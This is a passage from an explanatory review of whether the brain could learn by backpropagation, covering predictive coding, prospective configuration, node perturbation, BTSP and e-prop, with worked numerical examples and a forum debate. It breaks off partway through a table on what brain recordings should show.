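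## Predictive coding and how far it matches backpropagation

Predictive coding is the best-known model with the separate error neurons that O'Reilly argues against. It began as a theory of perception, not as an attempt to imitate backpropagation. In this theory, neurons at each level of the visual system predict the activity of the level below, and only the difference between the predicted and actual activity travels upward. *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain*, a review, notes that the original model learned without being given correct answers and developed representations similar to those in visual cortex after exposure to natural images.

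Whittington and Bogacz (2017), in *An Approximation of the Error Backpropagation Algorithm in a Predictive Coding Network*, later gave the predictive coding model correct answers to learn from and found that under some conditions it changes its weights almost exactly as backpropagation does. If the cortex uses predictive coding, and predictive coding amounts to backpropagation, then the cortex learns by backpropagation after all. Much of the later work has tested whether predictive coding does amount to backpropagation.

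### Settling before learning

To train a predictive coding network on correct answers, an experimenter fixes the input at one end and the answer at the other. Each layer then predicts the activity of the next layer toward the output. In Whittington and Bogacz's example of a child learning the sounds of letters, associative areas of the cortex would learn to predict activity in the auditory cortex. Each activity unit is paired with an error unit, whose value is the activity minus the prediction for it. The network's energy is half the sum of the squared errors, and both the activities and the weights change to lower it.

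In the two-weight chain from earlier, the input is 1 and the output is now fixed at its target, 2. Only the activity of the middle unit, x, is free to move. Its error is x − w1, the error at the output is 2 − w2x, and the energy is

E = ½(x − w1)² + ½(2 − w2x)²

With w1 = 0.5 and w2 = 2, an ordinary forward pass sets x to 0.5. The middle unit then has no error, the output has an error of 1, and the energy is 0.5. The middle unit's error pulls x back toward the prediction of 0.5, while the output's error, multiplied by w2, pushes x up. If x moves by a tenth of the net push at each step, it goes from 0.5 to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.85, and eventually settles at 0.9. There the middle unit's error is 0.4 and the output's error is 2 − 1.8 = 0.2, so the upward push of 2 × 0.2 balances the downward pull. The energy has fallen to 0.1.

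The weights change only after this settling. Each weight changes in proportion to the error of the unit it feeds into, multiplied by the activity of the unit it comes from. For w1 that is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, and for w2 it is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. Both factors are available at the synapse, so the rule is local. But the output's error must still come back multiplied by w2, so the network still has the weight transport problem.

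Backpropagation gave updates of 2 and 0.5 for the same chain. A different step size could compensate for the difference in overall size, but the proportions also differ. Backpropagation changes w1 four times as much as w2, while predictive coding changes it only 2.2 times as much. This is because settling spreads the error along the chain, leaving some at each unit, and also changes the activity that w2 multiplies. Both rules stop changing the weights when the output is right. If training continues in very small steps, predictive coding ends near w1 = 0.92 and w2 = 2.18, compared with 0.93 and 2.15 for backpropagation. The difference is small, but it shows that predictive coding is not simply gradient descent on the output error.

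### What it takes to make the two agree

Whittington and Bogacz traced the mismatch to changes in the middle layers' activities during settling. The error formulas of the two methods have the same form, but backpropagation uses the activities from the forward pass, while predictive coding uses the activities after settling. The two methods match more closely when the activities change less.

The activities move very little when the network's answer is already nearly right. If the target in the chain were 1.1 instead of 2, x would settle at 0.54 and the ratio of the updates would be 3.7, close to backpropagation's 4. Predictive coding therefore matches backpropagation best when the network's error is small.

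A modeller can also keep the activities still by weakening the pull of the target. Predictive coding treats each layer's activity as a noisy version of its prediction and divides each error by the noise variance assumed for that layer. Raising the output's variance from 1 to 100 makes x settle at about 0.519, the same value it reached under the weak nudge of equilibrium propagation. The ratio of the updates is then 3.85. But the middle unit's error falls from 0.4 to 0.019, and the step size has to grow about a hundredfold to compensate. Whittington and Bogacz concede that learning from such tiny error signals is less biologically plausible.

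Weakening the target also has a drawback. In a test on pairs of noisy numbers, a small predictive coding network with equal variances could predict either number from the other, almost as accurately as the best method for each direction. When Whittington and Bogacz raised the variance on one side to imitate backpropagation, the network became the most accurate at predicting that side but no longer predicted well in both directions. Imitating backpropagation was also unnecessary for good performance on MNIST, where networks with two hidden layers of 600 units reached a validation error of 1.7% to 1.8% with either variance setting, as did backpropagation.

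Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Predictive Coding Approximates Backprop along Arbitrary Computation Graphs*, proved a much more general match, which covers any program made of differentiable steps, including recurrent networks with complicated internal branching. Rosenbaum (2022), in *On the relationship between predictive coding and backpropagation*, pointed out that exact matches of this kind rely on the fixed prediction assumption, under which the network computes its predictions once, in the forward pass, and keeps using them while the activities settle. In the chain, the output's error then stays at 1 however much the middle unit moves. The middle unit settles at 2.5, where its error is 2, and the updates are 2 × 1 = 2 and 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, exactly as in backpropagation.

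| Version of the chain | Middle unit's activity | Update to w1 | Update to w2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Predictive coding | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.18 | 2.2 |
| Predictive coding, target 1.1 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.011 | 3.7 |
| Predictive coding, output variance 100 | 0.519 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 3.85 |
| Predictive coding, fixed predictions | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 4 |

The exact match requires an odd circuit. The middle unit's activity is 2.5, but the next layer's prediction and the update to w2 must both still use the old value of 0.5, so the circuit has to store that value somewhere else. Rosenbaum notes that the usual derivations of predictive coding do not produce this assumption of fixed predictions. The 2026 paper *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* adds that learning signals strongly influence neural activity in living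 animals, which is hard to reconcile with predictions that stay fixed.

Rosenbaum also proved that, if the settling step size is 1, the fixed-prediction version computes the exact gradients in as many iterations as the network has layers. Only one layer's error changes in each iteration, and the rest of the arithmetic is redundant. The procedure is "just backpropagation with extra steps", and any circuit that could carry it out could carry out backpropagation directly. There is therefore little reason left to call it more biologically plausible than backpropagation.

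Another way to match backpropagation is to cut the settling short. According to *A Theoretical Framework for Inference and Learning in Predictive Coding Networks* (2022), the errors match the backpropagation gradients after the first update of the activities, if the activities start from a forward pass. In the chain, this means changing w2 before the middle unit has moved and w1 one step later. In a deep network, each layer's weights would have to change at a different moment, and some mechanism would have to time these changes.

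All these methods also take longer than backpropagation on a conventional computer. Millidge and colleagues needed 100 to 200 settling iterations for each update, and each iteration took about as much computation as a backward pass. They argue that this running time is misleading for a brain, where all the neurons can settle at once, but they accept that even fifty rounds of signals would be too slow for an animal that has to react quickly. They suggest that the world usually changes slowly, so activity from a moment ago is already close to where it needs to settle. In Rosenbaum's tests on CIFAR-10, training took 848 seconds with fixed predictions and 58 seconds with backpropagation. Ordinary predictive coding, without fixed predictions, matched backpropagation's accuracy on MNIST, although its updates pointed in noticeably different directions. On the larger CIFAR-10 network, its loss kept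 growing.

### The "unification" on LessWrong

In 2021, before Rosenbaum's paper came out in a journal, a post on the forum LessWrong said that Millidge and colleagues had "unified" predictive coding and backpropagation. It described the two methods as different hardware implementations of the same algorithm, and argued that biological neurons cannot run backpropagation but could run predictive coding.

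Artificial networks play far more games of StarCraft than a person does to reach the same skill. Possible explanations include the size of the human brain, years of earlier learning, inborn structure, and a learning rule better than backpropagation. In the comments, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that the new result ruled out the last of these, because the brain uses predictive coding and predictive coding is basically backpropagation.

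Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, replied that the result was only weak evidence. It shows that one algorithm computes the same gradients as backpropagation, not that the brain runs that algorithm. Demski found it plausible that the brain does something broadly like predictive coding, but doubted that neuroscientists know enough to say which algorithm it uses. Some known methods also learn from much less data than neural networks do, but need more computation. Demski thought that humans' ability to learn from little data could equally suggest that the brain uses one of those methods.

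Demski's deciding question was whether an artificial network the size of a human brain, with human-like earlier experience, would learn from as little data as a person. If so, Demski had no objection to saying that the brain does something close to gradient descent. Kokotajlo estimated that a human life contains about a billion one-second learning experiences, roughly 10,000 times fewer than the scaling trends of artificial networks suggest are needed. Demski thought ten experiences a second was more realistic, which reduces the gap to about a thousandfold, and that differences in architecture might explain the rest. Both figures were rough guesses.

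Kokotajlo also suggested that the rule at the synapses could be close to backpropagation while the networks it produces run cleverer learning methods. A large artificial network might then learn the same methods. Demski answered that a slow learning rule would also be slow to find a faster one. The mathematical equivalence between predictive coding and backpropagation cannot settle this disagreement, which matters more than the equivalence does for what networks end up computing.

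Beren Millidge, the lead researcher on the 2020 paper, was also more cautious than the announcement. In a comment on another blog, Millidge wrote that predictive coding has the same weight transport problem as backpropagation, and that its one-to-one pairing of error neurons with activity neurons is too precise for a real brain. Millidge thought that if the brain does compute gradients, it probably uses them as one step within a more powerful method of inference.

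Demski mostly objected to the claim that the brain uses predictive coding. Rosenbaum's results also weaken the other half of Kokotajlo's argument, that predictive coding is equivalent to backpropagation, because the version that equals backpropagation is not the one neuroscientists derived from theories of perception.

### Prospective configuration

The work described so far treats the movement of the activities as a defect to minimize. Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, argue that this movement is what makes the rule useful. In what they call prospective configuration, the activity first moves to the state that the network should be in after learning, and the weights then change to make that state permanent. In backpropagation, the weights change first and the activity changes at the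 next presentation.

In the chain, the middle unit settles at 0.9 before any weight changes. If the weights then change with a step size of 1, w1 rises to 0.9, so the input alone now produces an activity of 0.9 in the middle unit. With w2 now at 2.18, the output becomes 0.9 × 2.18 = 1.96, close to the target of 2. With the same step size, backpropagation would raise both weights to 2.5 and the output to 6.25, so it has to take smaller steps.

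The main benefit Song and colleagues claim is less interference, meaning that learning does less damage to what the network already does correctly. They imagine a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day the bear has an ear injury, so it smells the salmon but hears nothing. Their model has one input, one middle unit and two outputs, and all its weights start at 1. Both outputs also start at 1, and the target is 0 for the sound and 1 for the smell.

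Suppose the units are linear and the step size is 0.2, as in their simulation. Backpropagation sends the sound's error of −1 back to the middle unit and lowers both weights on the path to the sound. The sound output falls to 0.64, but the smell output, which depends on the same middle unit, also falls, to 0.80. In the predictive coding network, the middle unit settles at 0.67. The smell is now higher than this activity predicts, so the smell output has a positive error and its weight increases. After one presentation, the sound output is 0.85 and the smell output is 0.97. After three, the sound output is 0.63, about the same as after one presentation with backpropagation, but the smell output is still 0.94.

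Song and colleagues measure interference by the cosine of the angle between the change in the output and the direction of the target, so a score of 1 means that the output moved straight toward the target. In the bear example, the first step scores 0.87 with backpropagation and 0.99 with predictive coding. They also measured the score in randomly generated linear networks with 64 units per layer and up to 25 layers of weights. With no hidden layers, the score is always 1. As layers are added, it drops for backpropagation and stays much higher for prospective configuration.

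They then compared the two rules on learning problems that animals face, choosing the best step size for each rule separately. Most of these tests used FashionMNIST, a set of 60,000 small training images of clothing in ten categories. In each of the following settings, prospective configuration made fewer errors:

- The network updated its weights after every image instead of averaging over a batch.
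- It had only a limited number of training images per category.
- It alternated between two tasks, classifying five of the categories for four updates and then the other five for four, up to 84 updates in all.
- Every 64 passes through the data, the meanings of five of the ten outputs changed places. The advantage here was particularly large.

Prospective configuration also did better with a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and on three simple control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart.

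The small size of the networks limits what these results show. The standard FashionMNIST network had only 32 units in each hidden layer and an error rate of about 12% in ordinary training. Song and colleagues kept it small because large networks exceed 95% accuracy on this dataset whichever rule trains them. This is reasonable for a study of learning speed, but it means that a large enough network can mask the differences between rules on an easy task. It is not yet known whether the rules would still perform differently in large networks on hard tasks.

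Song and colleagues also tested the idea against human behaviour. In one experiment, 24 people moved a stick to a target while a disturbance pushed it off course. During training, the disturbance pushed one way when the background was blue and the other way when it was red. Later, participants had a single trial that combined the red background with the push that had gone with blue. Afterward they compensated more strongly on blue trials, although that trial had not shown blue. The change was bigger than after a trial that combined the blue background with the push that had gone with red.

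A network with one hidden unit for each background reproduces this if its activity settles before its weights change. The familiar push partly activates the "blue" unit, so the weights leaving that unit change. With backpropagation, those weights stay the same, because the "blue" unit is silent when the background is red and the weights leaving a silent unit are not updated.

In the second human experiment, 16 people chose between two options, one of which paid better, and the better option occasionally switched. When participants changed options after a loss, brain scans showed a rise in the signal for expected reward. Losing on one option had apparently raised the value of the other, as expected if people know that one option is always better. Again, the settling network reproduced this pattern and the backpropagation network did not. Song and colleagues report a similar success with fear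 conditioning in rats, where an outcome can change what the animal has learned about an absent stimulus.

These results favour the view that brains work out what situation they are in before they learn from it, but they are weaker evidence about the learning rule. Researchers had already explained both human experiments with Bayesian models, in which people infer a hidden state of the world. The backpropagation networks in the comparison had no way for feedback to affect their activity. The experiments did not include a recurrent network that received the outcome as an input, which could infer the hidden state in its activity even if trained with backpropagation.

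Prospective configuration also complicates the case that cortex approximates backpropagation. Song and colleagues found it in other networks that settle before learning, including GeneRec, which O'Reilly proposed in 1996. A cortex that learns from changes in activity would follow backpropagation closely if those changes were small, but not if outcomes shift activity a great deal, as Song and colleagues think they do.

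### Scaling as of 2026

Predictive coding long lagged behind backpropagation on large problems, partly because the error signal fades as it spreads back through many layers. The doctoral thesis *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) describes training networks of more than 100 layers, although related work at that depth used the easy MNIST and FashionMNIST datasets. *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (2025) reports performance close to backpropagation's with 15 hidden layers on Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 small images in 200 categories.

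*Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (Kerjan, Høier and Scellier, June 2026) reported the first predictive coding results on the full ImageNet, which has 1.28 million images in 1,000 categories. The ten-layer convolutional network left the correct label out of its five best guesses on 13.23% of test images, compared with 12.20% for the same network trained by backpropagation. For the single best guess, the error rates were 33.81% and 32.35%. The predictive coding network did far better than direct feedback alignment had on ImageNet, and came close to what learned feedback weights achieved in 2019.

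But Kerjan and colleagues got this result with the weak nudge of equilibrium propagation, instead of fixing the output at the answer. They nudged the output both toward the answer and away from it, and compared the two settled states. In tests on a smaller network, nudge strengths from 0.1 down to 0.0002 all worked about equally well. With nudges that weak, the activities barely move. The result shows that a network can get gradients good enough for ImageNet by settling, which supports the claim that cortex could approximate backpropagation. It provides no evidence that prospective configuration keeps its advantages at that scale, because those advantages depend on the activities moving a lot.

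Kerjan and colleagues compared nudging with a method that moves the output directly to a point partway toward the answer. The two performed similarly on CIFAR-100, but nudging did much better on a shrunken version of ImageNet. Nudging works with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, and most of its advantage disappeared when they used squared error instead. Because much of the gap came from the loss function, the comparison is a poor test of whether large movements in activity are harmful.

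The ImageNet network is still not a realistic model of cortex. Its convolutional layers reuse the same weights at every position in the image, which separate synapses cannot do, and it relies on weight transport. Kerjan and colleagues also leave open whether hardware could carry out the settling efficiently. The 2025 work on Tiny ImageNet left even small transformers, the architecture behind large language models, for future research.

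## Local plasticity with reward signals and memory traces

Feedback alignment, the cortical microcircuit models and predictive coding all deliver a separate error signal to each neuron. Many neuroscientists doubt that brains do this. In *Brain-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, a survey of alternatives, Ororbia (2023) wrote that there is little to no neurophysiological evidence for learning by backpropagation. The rival view is that processes experimenters have observed at synapses are enough for learning. A synapse's strength changes with the activity of the two neurons it connects, the synapse keeps a chemical trace of that activity for a while, and chemicals such as dopamine reach it after rewards and failures.

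### Why correlation is not enough

In its simplest form, Hebbian learning changes a weight by the product of a step size, the sending neuron's activity and the receiving neuron's activity. In the two-weight chain, where the input is 1, w1 is 0.5 and w2 is 2, a step size of 0.1 raises both weights by 0.05 and the output from 1 to about 1.13. This reduces the error if the target is 2, but the rule would make the same changes if the target were 0, and the error would grow, because the rule does not include the target.

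Hebbian learning is still useful for tasks that have no right or wrong answers. In Hopfield networks, a classic model of memory, it stores patterns that the network can later complete from a fragment. Bredenberg and Savin (2023) note in *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity* that it is useful there because it creates stable patterns, not because it directly minimizes an objective.

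Timing is a second problem. Many synapses follow spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), in which a synapse strengthens if its input arrives just before the receiving neuron fires and weakens if the order is reversed. The two spikes have to occur within tens of milliseconds of each other. But a rat that turns left may find food five seconds later, long after the spikes that caused the turn.

Three-factor rules address both problems by adding a signal about the result. Atwi, Roux and colleagues (2026) tested a typical one in *Controlling the Humanoid Robot H1-2 With a Simulated Biologically Plausible Network*. Each synapse keeps an eligibility trace, c, which rises or falls depending on the order of the spikes and then fades. The weight changes in proportion to m × c, where m is a single number that every synapse receives. They set m to the recent average error minus the current error, so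 it is positive when the network does better than expected. Dopamine seems to work similarly in the brain, where its release reflects the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected.

A late signal can act on an earlier event only while the trace of that event lasts. In this rule, the trace fades with a time constant of 200 milliseconds, so less than 1% of it remains after a second. The shared signal also does not distinguish the synapses that caused the success from the others.

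### Learning from noise

Node perturbation is a three-factor rule that does estimate what each neuron contributed. It makes precise the earlier idea that neurons can learn from a scalar signal through random variation in their firing. In the form that *Towards Biologically Plausible Computing* (2024) gives, the weight from neuron j to neuron i changes by

Δw_ij = −(η/σ²) (L′ − L) ξ_i x_j

Here η is the step size, x_j is the activity of the sending neuron, ξ_i is the random noise added to the receiving neuron's activity, and σ² is the variance of that noise. L′ is the loss with the noise and L is the loss without it. Only L′ − L has to come from outside the synapse, and it is the same for every synapse. A brain cannot repeat the same moment without the noise to measure L, but it could use a running average of recent losses instead.

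In the earlier chain with two middle units, backpropagation gave the first unit a signal of −2 and the second a signal of +1. Suppose that noise moves each unit up or down by 0.01. If both go up, the loss falls by about 0.01, and the rule gives both units an estimate of about −1. This has the wrong sign for the second unit, because the first unit's effect on the loss was larger. If the first goes up and the second goes down, the loss falls by about 0.03, and the estimates are about −3 and +3. The other two combinations give the same estimates as these. The averages over all four are −2 and +1, the same as backpropagation's signals, although the estimates from any single trial can be misleading.

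Every additional neuron adds variation that the rule has to average away. Raman and O'Leary (2021), in *Frozen algorithms*, calculated how quickly this problem grows for a related rule, which changes every synapse at random and reverses the changes if the result does not improve. With N synapses, the alignment between one such change and the direction of steepest improvement averages about 0.8 divided by the square root of N, where 1 is perfect alignment and 0 is none.

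| Synapses or neurons perturbed independently | Typical alignment after one trial | Trials needed to get within 45 degrees of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 | about 100 |
| 10,000 | 0.008 | about 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0008 | about 1,000,000 |

The last column assumes that the learner averages over trials and gives more weight to changes that made a bigger difference. At two seconds per trial, a million trials would take 23 days without a break and give only one rough estimate of the gradient.

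Perturbing neurons takes fewer trials than perturbing individual synapses, because there are far fewer neurons. A layer of 1,000 neurons with 1,000 inputs each has a million synapses, so node perturbation needs about a thousand trials where synapse-by-synapse perturbation needs a million. *Scalable Perturbation Learning for Online Self-Supervised Learning in Echo State Networks* (2026) derives the same pattern for a single trained layer, where the extra variance grows in proportion to the number of outputs with node perturbation and to the square of that number with weight perturbation. Stronger noise does not solve the variance problem. *Node Perturbation Can Effectively Train Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (2023) reports that noise with a variance above about 0.001 began to disturb the network's activity and spoil the estimate.

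A more promising solution is to divide the network into groups that each get their own signal. *Scaling Forward Gradient With Local Losses* (2022) reports that perturbation-based learning scaled much better when small parts of the network each had a separate loss, with about a quarter of a million losses in one of the larger networks. This fits the proposal by Marblestone and colleagues that the brain has many objectives, but such a network no longer learns from a single shared signal.

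Some animals have wiring of this kind. The mushroom body, where fruit flies learn to associate smells with rewards and punishments, has 15 compartments, each with its own types of dopamine neuron. Raman and O'Leary describe an experiment in which flies needed different groups of these neurons to associate a smell with fructose than with aspartic acid, although both rewards made them approach the smell. The idea that young zebra finches learn their song by node perturbation led to specific predictions about the wiring of their song system, which anatomists later confirmed. These circuits are specialized, however, and neither case shows that a single signal, or even a few dozen, could train something as large as the cortex.

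### Storing a place after one event

Some synapses change a great deal after one event, which doesn't fit with slow averaging over trials. The best-studied example is in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, where place cells fire when an animal is in a particular spot. *Increased excitatory synapse size in hippocampal place cells compared to silent cells* describes several experiments in which a single long depolarization (a sustained rise in a cell's voltage) turned a silent cell into a place cell. Experimenters could also trigger this change artificially, at any location they chose.

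The mechanism is called behavioural timescale synaptic plasticity, or BTSP. As a mouse runs along a track, neurons that represent successive positions fire in turn. Halfway along, input from the entorhinal cortex, a neighbouring region, may trigger a plateau potential, a surge of voltage much longer than a spike, in one cell's dendrites. The plateau strengthens that cell's inputs that were active within a few seconds of it, including some that had already gone quiet. On the next lap, the cell fires as the mouse approaches the halfway point. Because the window is measured in time, running faster produces a wider place field, the stretch of track where the cell fires. Two seconds of activity cover 20 centimetres of track at 10 centimetres per second, and 60 centimetres at 30. *Formation of an expanding memory representation in the hippocampus* uses this link between speed and width as one sign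 that BTSP has occurred, and argues that BTSP is the main way that place cells form in CA1, one part of the hippocampus.

BTSP can also form responses to things other than places. In *Rapid formation of non-spatial hippocampal representations consistent with behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity* (2026), researchers imaged mice learning a memory task with smells. They saw large plateau-like events during the smells, after which the cells responded reliably to those smells. When they used light to trigger similar events in single neurons, new smell responses followed.

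But plateaus do not always create place fields. In CA3, a neighbouring part of the hippocampus, *Distinct types of dendritic Ca2+ spikes in CA3 pyramidal neurons* reports that only 3 of 63 plateaus created a new one. *The grand challenge in cellular neurophysiology* lists whether BTSP operates in the neocortex as an open question. Ordinary STDP may also work over longer delays than the classic experiments suggested. In *Irregular and bursty neuronal firing extend spike-timing dependent plasticity window*, Dembitskaya, Valtcheva and colleagues (2026) found that irregular and bursty firing, which is more like natural activity, extends the STDP window to behavioural timescales.

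BTSP solves the delay problem that STDP cannot, and its teaching signal can differ between cells because each cell has its own plateaus. However, a plateau only marks recent inputs for storage. It does not indicate whether the animal's behaviour was wrong, or which of many synapses several layers away should change to correct it. BTSP is therefore a good candidate for quick memory, but it does not yet solve the credit assignment problem, as backpropagation does.

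### Credit across time

Most neurons in the brain belong to loops, so a spike can affect the same neuron again many steps later. Engineers train artificial networks with loops, called recurrent networks, by backpropagation through time (BPTT). They make a copy of the network for every time step, all with the same weights, and treat the copies as the layers of one deep network. Atwi and colleagues' robot controller runs for ten seconds in steps of two milliseconds, which gives 5,000 copies. The computer runs the whole episode, stores the state of every neuron at every step, and then passes the error backward from the last copy to the first.

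To use backpropagation through time, a brain would have to store its full history and replay it in reverse. Millidge (2025) adds in *Generalizing E-prop to Deep Networks* that nothing about synaptic change in living animals suggests this, since synapses change during an experience or very soon after it. Crick's objections to ordinary backpropagation therefore apply even more strongly to backpropagation through time.

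Real-time recurrent learning, which Ronald Williams and David Zipser published in 1989, computes the same gradient without going backward. It tracks how much every neuron's current state depends on every weight, and updates these numbers as the network runs. But a network of 1,000 neurons with a million connections would need a billion such numbers and about a trillion multiplications at every step. Each synapse would have to hold a thousand traces, one for each neuron.

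E-prop, short for eligibility propagation, keeps only one. Bellec, Scherr and colleagues (2020), in *A solution to the learning dilemma for recurrent networks of spiking neurons*, proved that the gradient for the synapse from neuron i to neuron j is a sum over time steps t:

dE/dW_ji = Σ_t L_j(t) × e_ji(t)

The trace e_ji records how the synapse has affected its own neuron so far, including through slow changes inside that neuron, and can be computed without future information. The learning signal L_j is how much the loss E would change if neuron j fired slightly more at time t.

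The formula is exact up to this point. E-prop then approximates L_j, because a spike now can change the loss later through other neurons, and nobody can compute that effect in advance. It counts only the spike's direct effect on the current output, by summing the current output errors, each multiplied by a feedback weight for that neuron. These weights can copy the output weights, which brings back weight transport, or they can be random, as in feedback alignment.

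In a small example of e-prop, neuron A keeps half its activity from one step to the next. At step 1 it receives an input of 1 through a weight w, and the network reads the output at step 3. A's activity is w, then 0.5w, then 0.25w. The trace decays at the same rate, from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25. When an error arrives at step 3, e-prop multiplies it by 0.25, exactly as BPTT would.

Now suppose that A also inhibits a second neuron, B, with a weight of −1 and a delay of one step, and that B also keeps half its activity and feeds the output. By step 3, B's activity is −w, so the output is 0.25w − w = −0.75w. Raising w now lowers the output. BPTT multiplies the error by −0.75, but e-prop still uses 0.25, so it changes the weight in the wrong direction. How much this matters depends on how much of a neuron's influence on the output goes through other neurons.

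Bellec and colleagues tested e-prop on a simulated version of a rodent task. An animal runs along a virtual track, sees cues on its left and right, and later has to turn toward the side that had more of them. The cues came in the first 1,050 milliseconds of a 2,250-millisecond trial, and the learning signal was zero until the last 150. E-prop learned the task, though more slowly than BPTT. Both methods needed neurons whose firing threshold rises after they fire and recovers slowly. The threshold keeps a record of the cues, which e-prop's trace can use. E-prop also came close to BPTT at recognizing speech sounds. Similar scores do not show that the two methods produce the same computation, or that either produces what cortex does.

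### Recent work on credit across time

*Traces Propagation* (2025) classifies e-prop as local in time but not in space, because Bellec and colleagues' learning signal still has to reach each neuron from the output. In December 2025, Millidge, who led the earlier work on predictive coding, set out to extend e-prop to several recurrent layers. The trace for a lower layer feeds into a second trace for the layer above, and this second trace also decays at its own rate. If B sat in a layer above A and received A's activity without delay through a weight of 1, A's trace would be 1, 0.5 and 0.25 as before, and B's would be 1, 1 and 0.75. An error at B on the third step would then be multiplied by 0.75, the correct factor for updating w.

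Millidge ran no experiments and acknowledged the method's difficulties. Every set of weights needs its own traces in all the layers above it, which quickly becomes unmanageable. The information about how to change a weight in the first layer ends up in the top layer, and something has to send it back. The method also still has the weight transport problem. Millidge's work therefore shows that the mathematics extends to deep networks, but not that a brain could use the method.

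A November 2026 experiment by Atwi and colleagues is a more demanding test of the original e-prop. They trained a simulated network of 512 spiking neurons to copy an expert controller for a humanoid robot. They changed only the learning rule for the network's internal connections, and measured how much of a ten-second episode the simulated robot completed before it fell.

| How the recurrent connections learned | Share of the episode completed | Imitation error |
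|---|---|---|
| E-prop | 100% | 0.063 |
| BPTT | 98% | 0.065 |
| Fixed at random, only the output weights learned | 44% | 0.112 |
| Three-factor rule with one shared signal | 11% | 0.724 |

The three-factor rule did worse than leaving the connections unchanged, and it drove the neurons to fire 158 times a second, compared with about 10 for the others. Atwi and colleagues conclude that the decisive factor was whether feedback reached each neuron individually. I would not extend this conclusion to every rule with a shared signal.

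Their eligibility trace recorded the order of spikes. It did not record how far a neuron's activity had departed from its usual level, the quantity that lets node perturbation follow the gradient on average.

E-prop's success also came under favourable conditions. The expert supplied an error at every control step, so the experiment tested credit assignment across neurons much more than across time. The feedback weights were copies of the output weights, and e-prop's updates had an alignment of 0.99 with BPTT's. On the real robot, the e-prop network fell after three to nine seconds in every run. The BPTT network did about as badly, which suggests that the problem was the simulation rather than the learning rule.

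The group in Bern that used spike timing to align feedback weights has proposed a different way to approximate BPTT in real time. According to EBRAINS's *From brains to AI*, an announcement of the group's 2026 paper, the method relies on cortical neurons' ability to anticipate their own near-future output. In the simplest version, a neuron responds to its current voltage plus an extrapolation of where the voltage is heading, which makes up for the delay that slow membranes add at every layer. Errors can then travel through the network while the activity they refer to is still current. The neurons and synapses follow equations that reduce an "energy", a measure of how wrong the network is. A follow-up, *A Variational Latent Equilibrium for Learning in Neuronal Circuits* (Brandt, Haider and colleagues, 2026), starts from an energy of this kind, derives the continuous-time equivalent of BPTT,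 and then modifies it until every quantity is local in space and time.

This goes further than e-prop by covering many layers as well as time. But anticipating the near future probably helps less when a reward arrives seconds later, as in the rodent task. The Bern group is still looking for signs of its mechanism in brain data.

### Is all effective learning gradient descent?

E-prop approximates the gradient that BPTT computes, and node perturbation estimates it using noise, so the two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Blake Richards and Konrad Kording have argued that any rule that improves performance in small steps must agree with the gradient to some extent.

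When the weights change slightly, the loss changes by approximately the sum, over all weights, of the gradient times the weight change. If the loss falls, this sum must be negative, so the weight change points less than 90 degrees away from the negative gradient. In the two-weight chain, the gradient is −2 for w1 and −0.5 for w2. Feedback alignment with a backward weight of 0.5 increases both weights by 0.5 times the step size. The sum is then −2 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = −1.25 times the step size, and the loss falls. With a backward weight of −0.5, w1 decreases while w2 still increases, the sum is +0.75 times the step size, and the loss rises.

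*Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?* (Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov, 2024) proves that a rule that roughly agrees with the gradient is exactly gradient descent under some measure of distance. The direction of steepest descent depends on how the length of a step is measured. Predictive coding changed the two weights in the chain by 0.4 and 0.18, where backpropagation gave 2 and 0.5. If the squared length of a step is 5 times the squared change in w1 plus about 2.8 times the squared change in w2, gradient descent gives 0.4 and 0.18. In general, the measure is a symmetric matrix M with positive eigenvalues, and the update is the negative gradient multiplied by the inverse of M. The paper shows how to construct an M for any update that lowers the loss.

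The theorem still holds if the loss sometimes rises, as long as it falls over some longer window, because the average loss over that window then falls steadily. It requires changes that are continuous or sufficiently small, so it may not cover BTSP, which can rewrite a cell's inputs in one event. It also applies only to changes that improve the performance measure in question. *Beyond gradients* (Scott and Frank, 2024) describes useful plasticity that limits interference between tasks and need not line up with the gradient of the current task. The theorem could cover this plasticity if the loss included future tasks, but that would change what the brain is supposed to be minimizing.

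Because of this flexibility, we can learn little about brains from the theorem. Shoji and colleagues build M from the update and the gradient, so M can differ at every step and predicts nothing by itself. They also state that they do not offer a biologically plausible rule. For any update, they calculate the smallest possible ratio between M's largest and smallest stretching factors. The ratio is 1 for exact gradient descent, about 6 for an update 45 degrees away from that direction, and about six million for a single trial of random perturbation across a million synapses. All three count as gradient descent, but only the first two would be much use for training a large network.

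The objective is just as hard to identify. Bredenberg and Savin show that infinitely many objectives can share the same minimum, so knowing that a set of weights is best for one of them is not enough to tell which one the synapses were minimizing. In the extreme case, a theorist could say that the brain's objective is to behave exactly as it does, which would fit all the data without explaining any of it.

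A theory that fixes the measure of distance in advance is easier to test. *Natural-gradient learning for spiking neurons* measures distance by changes in a neuron's output rather than in its synapses. It predicts that neurons whose output rises less steeply with their input learn faster, while ordinary gradient descent on the weights predicts the opposite. The choice of measure can also affect which solution a network reaches when several fit the data.

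Researchers still dispute how much information each synapse receives about its own effect on the result, how that information arrives, and whether it stays accurate as the network grows. Rules that rely on one shared signal get predictably worse with network size. Signals matched to each neuron's own contribution would avoid that limit.

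## What recordings from brains show about teaching signals

Simulations can show that a learning rule is able to train a network, but not that any brain uses it. To test whether a brain does, experimenters have to look for teaching signals in living neurons. The models described so far predict different signals.

| If the cortex learns from... | ...recordings should show |
|---|---|
| one shared reward signal | teaching signals that move in the same direction in all neurons |
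| errors in the apical dendrites | a signal in each neuron's dendrites that differs from its output and depends on whether the neuron helps or hinders |
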